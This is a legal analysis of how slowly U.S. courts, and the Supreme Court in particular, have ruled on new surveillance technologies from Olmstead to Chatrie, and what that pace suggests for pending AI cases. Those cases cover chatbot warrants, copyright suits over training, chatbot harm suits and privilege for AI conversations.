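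Disagreement among appeals courts has mattered less to the Supreme Court's choice of cases than its rule on certiorari suggests. The justices heard *Olmstead* even though, according to Kerr, no earlier case about federal wiretapping had reached the federal courts. They heard *Kyllo* even though every federal appeals court that had settled the question agreed. They turned down a phone-search case in 2010 and decided two others in 2014.

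All of these obstacles affect which cases appear in the table, which includes only disputes that reached the Court and ended in a ruling. The NSA collected the country's call records for nine years without any appeals court deciding whether the program was constitutional, and the justices have never ruled on tower dumps. Those delays have no end date, so the table leaves them out and its averages are too low. Eleven rulings are also too few for fine comparisons, and a different selection would change the pattern. For example, the table omits three aerial surveillance rulings from 1986 to 1989 that Solove lists. The police won all three, so the government's record since *Knotts* is better than the table suggests.

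### Correcting a ruling takes longest

*Olmstead* stood for 39 years before *Katz*, and *Smith* stood for 39 years before *Carpenter* limited it. The match is a coincidence, but both periods are far longer than the decade or so that courts usually take to reach a first ruling. *Miller* has stood for 50 years.

Kerr thinks the Court would probably have reached the result in *Katz* much earlier if it had not first decided *Olmstead* wrongly, though he admits that nobody can be sure. *Carpenter* indirectly supports his view. It has the longest delay between use and ruling in the table, and in the meantime appeals courts relied on *Miller* and *Smith* to approve the practice. An old ruling can therefore also delay the first ruling on a related technology.

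New justices are a weaker explanation. Every seat on the Court changed hands between *Smith* and *Carpenter*, but *Olmstead* was still good law in 1961, after every seat had changed hands since that decision too.

The move from *Carpenter* to *Chatrie* is a closer test. In Dorf on Law's *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine*, Tokson notes that Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett joined the Court between the two decisions and that both accepted *Carpenter*. Kavanaugh, who replaced a *Carpenter* dissenter, voted for Chatrie, while Barrett, who replaced a member of the *Carpenter* majority, voted against him. The two changes canceled out, and the sixth vote came from Gorsuch, who was on the Court for both cases.

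### How the justices reasoned

The results correspond closely to the kind of reasoning the justices used. When they relied on physical categories, the result depended on how police had installed the device. The government won in *Olmstead*, where agents had not entered the defendants' property, and lost in *Jones*, where they had attached a device to a car.

When courts compared a technology with something older, the police won. The majority in *Miller* compared a bank to a confidant who might turn informer, in *Smith* a telephone switch to an operator, and in *Knotts* a beeper to a police car following at a distance. Each comparison is reasonable for one check, one call or one trip, but none accounts for how easily police can repeat the surveillance. A police car needs officers in it and can follow only one driver at a time.

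In *Katz*, *Kyllo*, *Riley*, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the justices asked what a method lets police learn, how much, and about how many people, and the police lost each time.

The match may be less impressive than it looks, because a judge who wants to approve a device has good reason to compare it with something the law already allows. In *Riley* the government compared a phone to a wallet, and Roberts could have accepted the comparison. The evidence on durability is also limited. Of the two rulings that the Court later overturned or limited, one relied on physical entry and the other on an older analogy, while *Katz* has lasted 59 years. But *Kyllo*, *Riley* and *Carpenter* are all less than 39 years old, the age at which *Olmstead* was overturned, so it is too early to say whether they will last.

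### Kerr's theory

Kerr argues that search rules that can look arbitrary make sense as the result of equilibrium-adjustment, in which courts tighten or loosen the rules to restore a balance of power that a new technology has upset. For example, police need a warrant to scan a house's walls for heat from the street, but they can photograph the same house from an airplane without one.

Kerr starts from an imaginary Year Zero, when neither criminals nor police have any tools. Officers can watch people in public, question witnesses, search houses and make arrests, and the rules for doing so set an initial balance. The Court adds protection when a new tool makes evidence much easier to get, as it did for the thermal imager, and removes some when a tool makes evidence much harder to get. Cars helped criminals, so police may search a car without the warrant they would need for a house. Some inventions,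 such as the telephone, help both sides, and judges have to consider both effects.

Kerr thinks judges can do this without agreeing on a philosophy or measuring anything, just as someone who was comfortable in a light jacket knows to put on a heavier one after dark without calculating heat loss. The method should also keep the law stable. After *Katz*, many people expected the rules to change widely, but the Court soon reaffirmed its older rules on undercover agents who wear microphones and on searches of open fields because, Kerr argues, nothing about those practices had changed.

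The table gives the theory mixed support. The Court added protection in *Katz*, *Kyllo*, *Jones*, *Riley*, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, and in each case police had gained an easy way to learn something that had been hard to learn. It added none in *Olmstead*, *Miller*, *Smith* or *Knotts*. Kerr thinks *Olmstead* was an error that *Katz* corrected. He thinks *Smith* and *Knotts* preserved the old balance, because the phone call replaced a meeting that police could have watched and the beeper replaced an officer following the car.

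Slobogin answered in 2011 that this works only if colonial investigators had superhuman powers or numbered in the hundreds. Nobody in a colonial town could have followed a traveler continuously for months or listed everyone he contacted. Slobogin thought *Miller* fit even worse, since most eighteenth-century transactions left no record.

Slobogin also argued that Kerr's theory does not fix a starting point. In *Kyllo*, Scalia could measure the thermal imager against colonial life and Stevens could measure it against the tools police already had, and both could claim to be keeping the balance. *Jones* was pending when Slobogin wrote, and he noted that the theory would fit either result. His broadest objection was that the theory was originalism in disguise, meaning that it tied judges to the eighteenth century. The founders left no baseline for airport checkpoints or drug tests in schools.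 They also knew nothing of modern police states, which may have made people today more worried about having their data collected.

Kerr replied in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* (2012) that the baseline is the period just before the new technology, whenever that was. By then the Court had decided *Jones*, and he used its three main opinions as evidence. Scalia tried to preserve the privacy people had in 1791, Alito the privacy they had before computers, and Sotomayor the privacy they had before the digital age. Kerr also pointed out that Justice Black had attacked *Katz*, a clear case of adjustment, on originalist grounds.

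This is a good answer to the charge of originalism. But Kerr conceded that judges can choose different reference points and that the theory does not determine who should win. He was satisfied that it "frames the debate", which may be enough for explaining old cases but helps little in predicting new ones. A decade after publishing the theory, Kerr thought it had held up, according to the Brennan Center's *Amendment IV*. Yet he had opposed the result in *Carpenter*, and he called *Chatrie* a "surprising opinion" in Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*.

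### Has the Court given up analogy?

In his 2026 review, Tokson calls Kerr's account "virtually unfalsifiable" as a description of the cases. In his book, Kerr says courts should apply the old rule by analogy unless a technology is transformative, in which case they should adjust the rule. Since there is no test for when a technology becomes transformative, a court can do either and still follow Kerr.

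Tokson also thinks analogy tends to protect too little. Kerr reads *Katz* as protecting conversations in a place like a phone booth, and Tokson objects that the government could then tap a cell phone call made from a remote mountaintop. He concludes in Dorf on Law that the Court has abandoned this approach and now asks directly how much privacy a surveillance method takes away. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both protected data other than the contents of a communication, and Kerr's analogies would leave most such data unprotected. No other justice in *Chatrie* supported the main alternative, Gorsuch's property theory, although Google had come close to calling the data its users' property.

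Tokson is right about the direction of the location cases, but courts have not stopped using analogies. Roberts compared phone tracking to an ankle monitor in *Carpenter*, and Alito built much of his *Chatrie* dissent on an imaginary travel agency. Truth on the Market's *Chatrie and the Court's Pretzel Logic* criticizes the majority for keeping "badly aging Fourth Amendment doctrine". *Miller*, *Smith* and *Knotts* remain in force, so a trial judge facing an unfamiliar kind of record must still decide whether it is more like a bank statement or a phone's location history. The recent votes can't settle the dispute between Tokson and Kerr, because the Court would have ruled for Carpenter whether it was protecting privacy directly or restoring an old balance.

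### Does waiting help?

Kerr advises judges to wait until a technology has settled, because they can't tell before then how far it has upset the balance. His main example is *Olmstead*. Kerr writes that telephones were relatively new in 1928 and that their role had changed remarkably by 1967. The justices could have waited for a later case, or at least said their answer was tentative.

The table supports half of this argument. A wrong early ruling seems to delay the right one, as the two 39-year figures suggest. But waiting did not reliably produce better rulings. When the Court decided *Smith* in 1979, pen registers had been in wide use for at least a decade, on a telephone network that was a century old. Its reasoning still worked badly once computers could collect everyone's numbers. *Riley* came only about seven years after the first known phone search, and no justice has yet called for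 undoing it. The technology in *Smith* had settled and then changed again, and waiting cannot protect a court against that kind of change.

It is also unclear how long courts should wait. According to Tokson, Kerr thinks *Carpenter* was premature because the location records were not precise enough to justify an adjustment. By then, police had been using phones to track people for at least 25 years.

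### Congress or the courts

Kerr's advice to wait depends on legislatures acting in the meantime. In *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies*, Kerr (2004) objected to what he called the popular view that courts should respond first when technology threatens privacy, with legislatures "a distant second". He argued that judges learn too little about a technology to regulate it well. In a passage he reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Fourth Amendment, New Technologies, and the Case for Caution*, he wrote that judges rely on a brief record, narrow arguments and a short hearing, and usually cannot tell whether the facts of a case are typical.

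Solove replied that judges can learn what they need from experts and outside briefs. Kerr had cited a trial judge who misunderstood how internet companies respond to court orders, but Solove pointed out that Kerr then filed a brief in that case and the appeals court corrected the mistake. Solove also doubted that members of Congress understand technology better than judges do.

Solove relied mainly on the statutes as evidence. Several have no exclusionary rule, so a defendant gains little by proving a violation. Some protect information only when certain companies hold it. For example, federal medical privacy rules covered hospitals and insurers but not medical websites. Congress had also been slow to act. Kerr complained that the Court did not rule on pen registers until 1979, but Congress did not regulate them until 1986. Solove counted only five major changes to federal surveillance law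 between 1900 and 2005, in 1934, 1968, 1978, 1986 and 2001. The unpopular 1934 wiretap law lasted 34 years, almost as long as *Olmstead*.

Kerr objected that Solove was comparing real statutes with an ideal Fourth Amendment that the courts had never applied. This is fair about the past, since the Court offered no protection in *Miller* and *Smith*, and any statute was an improvement. Solove answered that the question was what courts should do from then on, and that in many areas they would have done better to apply the Amendment. He doubted that either courts or legislatures had a strong general advantage.

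The record on speed favors Kerr. Congress responded to *Olmstead* in six years, to *Miller* in under three and to *Smith* in seven. The Court took 39 years to revisit each of *Olmstead* and *Smith*, and it has never overruled *Miller*. Congress was also quick in a case outside the table. In 1978 the Court let police search a student newspaper's office with an ordinary warrant, and Congress restricted such searches two years later. But Solove notes that Congress did nothing after the Court allowed highly magnified aerial photographs in 1986.

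The record supports Solove on the strength of the statutes. None of the laws that followed *Olmstead*, *Miller* and *Smith* required a warrant. Congress passed the strongest surveillance statute, Title III, only after the Court had ruled for the defendants in *Berger* and *Katz*.

Letting Congress go first had another drawback in *Carpenter*, where the conviction stood because the FBI had relied on a weaker standard that Congress set in 1994.

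## What courts have done with AI so far

By December 2026 the Supreme Court had not decided a case about a chatbot or about how companies train AI models. The record consists mostly of trial court rulings, along with some large settlements and one appeals court decision on training. Many of the disputes do not involve the police. Copyright owners, bereaved parents and defendants worried about their own notes have all asked judges to apply much older rules to AI.

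### Warrants for chatbot conversations

Police can get a suspect's chatbot conversations from his device or from the company that runs the chatbot. If they take them from a phone, *Riley* already requires a warrant. Federal agents had warrants when they investigated Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom prosecutors accuse of setting a brush fire on January 1, 2025 that later became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. On his phone they found ChatGPT images of a burning city. On April 15, 2026, a federal judge refused to suppress the evidence, finding that the government had relied on more than his presence near the scene (Clough 2026, *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images*). A judge would have asked the same question about warrants that turned up photographs or text messages.

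Jurors heard in June that the suspect in a Los Angeles fire had asked ChatGPT for images of a burning city months before the fire, and had cursed at it when it told him the scenes were too violent (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City*, 2026). *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) cites a Washington Post survey that found at least 12 cases in two years involving chatbot histories.

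Requests to the company are harder to classify, because under the third-party doctrine a user may have no Fourth Amendment rights in what he typed. The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for a user's conversations was issued in September 2025. Homeland Security agents in Maine were investigating child exploitation and knew their suspect only by a username. He had told an undercover investigator about harmless exchanges with ChatGPT, including a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant identified him by that prompt and ChatGPT's replies. It ordered OpenAI to disclose his name, login details and internet addresses for April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

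Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Stored Communications Act requires a warrant for prompts and replies. The Act protects the contents of a communication more strongly than records about it, such as the location records the FBI used the Act to get in Carpenter's case. She writes that for more than 20 years courts have treated what people send to a website as a communication, even though only a computer receives it. The government seems to agree. The Maine agent cited the Act, and the FBI later used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the Maine agent may have just copied his usual wording for email warrants.

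OpenAI's policy is to release conversations only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants. Because investigators have been getting warrants, judges have seldom had to decide whether the Constitution requires one. As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal court that had decided the question. Users therefore depend on company policy and the Stored Communications Act, both less secure than a constitutional ruling. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held the Act partly unconstitutional because it protected emails too weakly.

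Even a defendant who objects may not get a ruling on whether his AI records are privileged. In *United States v. Kim*, a man charged with securities fraud asked a Manhattan federal judge to quash a warrant to OpenAI for his ChatGPT records. He said the search would expose his defense strategy because he had used AI tools for "case-related research". The judge refused in June 2026 without deciding the privilege question, and left him free to claim privilege over particular items later, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026).

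### Does Chatrie protect a chat log?

The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* the same month. Suarez and Mieczkowski, who advise defense lawyers, extend it to chatbot users by relying on Justice Kagan's description of Location History as "a personal journal". She compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user reasonably views as his own even when Google stores them. A chat log is more like a journal than a list of coordinates is, because people explain their plans and motives in it. Suarez and Mieczkowski concede that *Chatrie* rests on the privacy of a person's movements, so they would use *Warshak* to establish that the words themselves are private.

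Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think the Court now asks how sensitive the data is and whether the user shared it because he wanted the company to see or use it. A prosecutor could argue that chatbot users do want this, since they type to get an answer. But they want software to process their words, as email users want a spam filter to, and few expect an employee to read the conversation. The defense has the stronger argument. Still, as of July, Suarez and Mieczkowski knew of no controlling answer from the Supreme Court or from the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida.

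The outcome is less clear when police do not have a suspect. OpenAI identified the man in Maine from his words, and Pfefferkorn infers that it could probably list every account that entered a given prompt. Stanford CIS (2025) asked whether judges would approve such "reverse prompt warrants" as readily as they had approved geofence warrants, and whether prosecutors would look for a friendly judge. *Chatrie* did not settle what a warrant to search many people must contain to be valid. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning in *Smith*, the 2024 geofence case, a warrant requiring OpenAI to search everyone's conversations would probably be invalid.

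Colorado's highest court took a different approach in *Seymour*, the keyword case. It said judges must examine a warrant for search histories with "scrupulous exactitude" because typing a search is a form of expression. Suarez and Mieczkowski think this applies even more strongly to prompts, and that users may have a stronger challenge under the First Amendment than under the Fourth. Their argument has the advantage of not depending on the third-party doctrine.

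### License plate readers and video analysis

An automated license plate reader photographs passing cars, and software adds each plate, time and place to a database. Some systems now let officers search by description. The Congressional Research Service quotes one company's example, "white F-150 with a ladder in the back".

Federal courts have generally sided with the police on license plate readers. Some judges reason that nobody can expect privacy in a plate that anyone on the road can read. Others have found police searches of the databases less revealing than the 127 days of phone location records in *Carpenter*. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, two drivers sued in October 2024 over a network of more than 170 cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, and a federal judge ruled for the city in January 2026. Because the drivers wanted to stop the program rather than exclude evidence, the court could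 not use the good-faith exception to avoid the constitutional question.

Police have lost when the surveillance covered nearly everyone. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the full Fourth Circuit held that Baltimore could not use aircraft to record people's movements across much of the city for 12 hours a day without a warrant. The judges relied on *Carpenter* and on how much the recordings revealed about their associations.

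Judges who approved the use of cameras have warned that adding AI could change the result. One trial judge asked when linking cameras to a larger network, or enhancing the images with AI, would make their use a search. A federal appeals court approved the use of a pole camera but said it might be more concerned if police combined such cameras with facial recognition, automated tracking or AI. These warnings resemble Justice Rehnquist's promise in *Knotts* to consider dragnets if they ever occurred, and they do not settle what police may do now.

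AI reduces the labor that surveillance takes. Detectives used to have to sit through recorded video, but software can search months of footage from hundreds of cameras for one car. Chief Justice Roberts gave low cost as a reason for protection in *Carpenter*, though Tokson found that lower courts seldom mention it. *Chatrie* may not help drivers much either. Laperruque and Ringrose point out that Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper had tracked a car only on public roads, and plate readers also watch only public roads. They think it would be illogical to protect people inside a church or clinic while letting police record everyone who enters and leaves. That is a good objection to continuous tracking, but a court could accept it and still let an officer look up a single sighting, so judges would again have to decide how much tracking is too much.

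### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Copyright owners' cases about AI have reached higher courts than criminal defendants' cases have. The copyright cases depend largely on fair use, a doctrine that sometimes lets people copy protected work without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. A use that adds something new or has a different purpose counts as "transformative", which favors the copier.

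Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. To train it, Ross hired a company to write about 25,000 memos, each with a question and several passages graded from great to irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors add to opinions. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross shut down its platform in 2021, blaming the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

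Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, considered the fair use question twice. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), he left it to a jury. He thought the copying might resemble older cases in which programmers had lawfully copied a rival's code as a step toward making a different product. On February 11, 2025, he changed his mind, ruling that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use, as the ABA Journal reported. He reasoned that the programmers had needed to copy code to reach the ideas inside it, while Ross had no such need to copy the headnotes. He allowed an immediate appeal because he considered both main issues "hard under existing precedent", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument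 on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026).

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit affirmed in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the first federal appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) acknowledged that Ross had presented the case as one about the future of legal technology but called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and Ross had used them for a very similar purpose in order to compete directly with Westlaw, even running advertisements that compared the two products.

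She noted that Ross's program did not generate text and could only return passages from existing opinions. A court could therefore reach a different result for a chatbot, although Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect both sides in pending AI cases to test her reasoning almost immediately.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. There are not many ways to summarize a holding in a sentence or two, and Thomson Reuters generally tells its editors to follow the court's language. Bibas had partly addressed this by counting only headnotes that the memo question closely matched and that differed clearly from the opinion. That test shows whether the memo writers copied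 the headnote or the opinion, but it does not prove that the editor had many other ways to state the point.

Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reported that Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question" at every turn. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the court refused on December 2, 2026, and that Ross's lawyers said they would petition the Supreme Court. The first appeals ruling came more than six years after the suit was filed and five years after the product shut down. *Chatrie* also concerned a service that no longer worked as it had when the dispute began.

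### Two fair use rulings in one week

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative AI within two days of each other. The first case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, began in August 2024, when authors sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on their books. On June 23, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". He compared the model to a reader who studies books to become a writer. He said the authors' complaint that Claude would produce competing works could equally be made about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

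Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison on June 25 in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which authors had filed in July 2023. He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. In his view, AI could harm authors by flooding the market with similar books, even if it copied none of their sentences. He concluded that training on protected work without permission would often be illegal. Meta still won because the authors had barely raised this argument and offered no meaningful evidence for it.

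Alsup's comparison has the same weakness as Justice Blackmun's comparison to a telephone operator in *Smith*, because both leave out how easily a machine can repeat what it does. Chhabria considered scale, as Roberts had in *Carpenter*. But he did not decide the case on his theory about scale, and it will be difficult to measure how many sales an author lost to a flood of AI books.

Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated books differently, holding that it was not fair use to keep the more than seven million copies the company had downloaded from pirate sites in a permanent library. After he let the authors sue as a class, Anthropic faced a trial with potentially enormous damages. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026 (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). Because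 the case settled, the Ninth Circuit never reviewed Alsup's ruling on training.

### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

Authors began suing OpenAI in 2023, and the *New York Times* sued it and Microsoft that December. In 2025 a panel of judges combined the main suits in Manhattan, where they were still pending in November 2026.

AI lawsuits have already affected people who are not parties to them. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT outputs, including conversations that users had deleted, for the copyright owners suing it. Judge Sidney Stein refused to undo the order on June 26, 2025. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The court later scaled back the order, but the copyright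 owners could still obtain what OpenAI had already saved.

The order put ChatGPT users in somewhat the same position as Mitch Miller, whose banks kept copies of his checks because a statute required them to. It could also weaken a property argument like Justice Gorsuch's in *Chatrie*, which relied partly on the user's power to delete his data.

### Chatbot harms

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with role-playing chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She argued, among other things, that the app was a defective product.

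The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case partly on First Amendment grounds. They compared the chatbot's replies to films, music and video games, because courts had rejected earlier suits that blamed such works for a suicide or a shooting. On May 21, 2025, she let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the defendants had compared the output to other media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expression.

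Conway was unusual in this record in asking what had to be true for the old comparison to work. Video game designers choose the ideas their games express, whereas people at Character Technologies chose the training data and the characters but not the sentences that Setzer read. The counterargument is that readers can value words regardless of their source, and that a government free to regulate all chatbot output could censor it for the opinions it contains. Conway left that dispute for later.

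She also had to decide whether an app can be a product, since product liability law developed around physical goods. She allowed claims over defects in the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not over the ideas it expressed. This was a sensible way to let the case continue, but it may be hard to separate a chatbot's design from what it tells people.

Neither question reached an appeals court. In January 2026, about fifteen months after Garcia sued, the parties told the judge they had agreed to settle. They did not publish the terms.

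Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, alleging that the company had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. A judge may be able to rule on a claim that a company misled its customers without deciding whether a chatbot's replies are speech.

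In a separate suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Courts can act quickly when a plaintiff needs emergency protection. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, saying that ChatGPT had fueled her former boyfriend's delusions about her while he used it to harass her. Within about a week, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). He could do this without deciding whether OpenAI was liable.

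### Are conversations with a chatbot privileged?

Two old rules protect a person's preparations for a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation. Its main purpose is to keep an opponent from reading a lawyer's strategy.

Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defenses after he learned he was a target of the investigation. He later shared the reports with his lawyers. FBI agents with a warrant seized about 31 of these documents from his home, and Heppner claimed that attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine protected them. On February 10, 2026, less than four months after his indictment, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors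 could read them.

In his written opinion in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) treated Claude as a third party that was not a lawyer, and discussions of law between two non-lawyers are not privileged. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer. Rakoff also thought the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs, trained on them and might disclose them to others, including regulators. Sharing the documents with counsel afterwards could not make them privileged.

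Some commentators had likened a chatbot to a word processor in the cloud. Rakoff answered that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either, and that every recognized privilege depends on a trusting human relationship. He was more receptive to comparing Claude with an accountant or other expert whom a lawyer brings in to help. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, the privilege might have covered the conversations. Rakoff also denied work-product protection, because Heppner had acted alone and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

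The first ground is enough to support the ruling on privilege. The argument from the privacy policy is weaker because it would also apply to email. Email companies store messages and reserve the right to disclose them in some circumstances, yet people do not lose the privilege by emailing their lawyers. Rakoff also quoted a January 2026 order in the OpenAI copyright litigation, under which users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they have "voluntarily disclosed" to the company. This is close to the language of *Miller* and *Smith*, whose reasoning Kagan refused to apply to phone location in *Chatrie* in June. *Chatrie* does not undo Rakoff's decision, because a document can be private enough to require a warrant without being privileged.

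On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case. The defendant wanted to see how the plaintiff, who was representing herself, had used ChatGPT in the lawsuit. Patti held that the work product doctrine protected the material. He reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so she had not disclosed anything to an adversary by typing into one. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* presents the two rulings as a pair.

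The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The federal rule for civil cases expressly protects documents that a party prepares herself. Rakoff's version of the doctrine protects a lawyer's strategy, and Warner had no lawyer. A person can also waive attorney-client privilege by telling almost any outsider, but she usually loses work product protection only by letting her opponent see the material. Still, the two judges disagreed about what a chatbot is. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, an earlier copyright suit brought by authors, a California federal judge avoided that question. The judge held in August 2024 that prompts written by the plaintiffs' lawyers were work product because the choice of questions revealed the lawyers' thinking.

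### Sorting the rulings

| Case | Began | Ruling | Older idea the judge used | How the court handled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross* | 2020 | February 2025; affirmed September 2026 | Copying to compete with the original | Old rule unchanged |
| *Kadrey* | July 2023 | June 2025 | Harm to the market for the original | Old rule adapted |
| OpenAI and Microsoft copyright suits | 2023 | None on fair use by November 2026 | – | Pending |
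| *Bartz* | August 2024 | June 2025 | A reader learning to write | Old rule unchanged for training; piracy claims settled |
| *Garcia* | October 2024 | May 2025 | A defective product | Product rule adapted; speech question avoided; settled |
| *Schmidt* | October 2024 | January 2026 | Tracking as in *Carpenter* | Old rule unchanged |
| *Warner* | 2024 | February 2026 | A tool | Old rule unchanged |
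| *Rinderknecht* | 2025 | April 2026 | A warrant for a phone | Old rule unchanged |
| *Heppner* | October 2025 | February 2026 | A third party who is not a lawyer | Old rule unchanged |
| *Kim* | 2025 | June 2026 | – | Question avoided |

These delays run from the date someone filed the suit or brought the charges, so they are not directly comparable with those in the search cases, which run from the disputed act. Sorting the rulings also takes judgment. Alsup's could count as adapting fair use, since no earlier judge had applied it to a model that writes books. It is in the unchanged group because he thought the comparison with a human reader answered the authors' main objection.

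Six of the nine cases with rulings fall mainly in the unchanged group, but the rulings in that group differ considerably. Rakoff and Patti both applied established doctrine and reached different results, as did Alsup and Bibas. The differences came partly from the facts and the rules, and partly from the choice of comparison, such as whether a chatbot is more like a stranger or a typewriter, which established doctrine does not determine.

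The judges avoided the constitutional questions more often than other questions. Conway did not decide whether model output is speech, and the judge in *Kim* could leave privilege for later because prosecutors had a warrant. Both had reasonable grounds for waiting, since a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has no evidence yet about how the model works, and a judge cannot easily assess a claim of privilege over conversations that nobody has collected.

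Two of the cases that had gone furthest toward testing the law on generative AI ended in settlements. A company can pay to end a private lawsuit before or after an unfavorable ruling, which leaves an appeals court with nothing to review. A prosecutor cannot pay a defendant to end a case, though a plea bargain can also prevent appellate review. Ross had already shut down by the time its case reached an appeals court, so it had no business left to protect by settling.

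## How long courts may take over advanced AI

In the eight search cases with a known starting date, the Supreme Court first ruled on a technology 7 to 25 years after police began using it, with a median between ten and eleven years. Since *Kyllo*, cases have taken about seven years on average from the disputed act to the ruling. If the median delay held for AI, the justices would rule in about 2033 on practices that became common when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in about 2036 on practices that began in 2025.

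Those dates need adjusting because most AI disputes are not about police searches. The adjustments and resulting dates are this report's estimates, except for forecasts taken from a source.

### How AI disputes differ from search cases

Search law grew mostly out of criminal appeals, and a convicted defendant has little to lose by appealing. Most AI disputes are civil suits, which often settle, as the authors' case against Anthropic did. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus (2025) rated settlement the most likely single outcome, at 33%, of the copyright suit that Disney and Universal brought over an AI image generator.

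Settlements will probably delay a Supreme Court ruling on training without preventing one. There are dozens of plaintiffs, and a company that settles with one group still faces the others. Anthropic, for example, is still defending a suit by music publishers.

Many companies also require their users to take complaints to a private arbitrator, whose decision sets no precedent. This will keep some claims by chatbot users out of court. The requirement does not affect people who never accepted the company's terms, such as an author whose book a developer copied or a business that someone else's AI agent damaged.

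Large litigants can afford to take a case to the Supreme Court, but they can also afford to contest every step on the way. Oracle sued Google in 2010 for copying computer code, and the Supreme Court ended the case in 2021, after two trials, two appeals and two requests for the justices to hear it. In the copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on November 6 he allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs. The economist Joseph Stiglitz joined one supporting the publishers and authors, and the American Library Association filed one supporting the companies. Judges who receive this many briefs are less likely to misunderstand the technology, but they need time to read them.

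AI also raises questions in many fields of law at once. This makes the justices more likely to hear some AI case soon, but it does not shorten the wait for any particular answer, because a copyright ruling will not settle who pays when an agent causes harm. The justices may also decline to hear a case. On March 2, 2026, they refused without comment to hear the case of Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had applied to the Copyright Office in 2018 to register a picture with his AI system as its author (Bomboy 2026, in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

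### AI-drafted lawsuits

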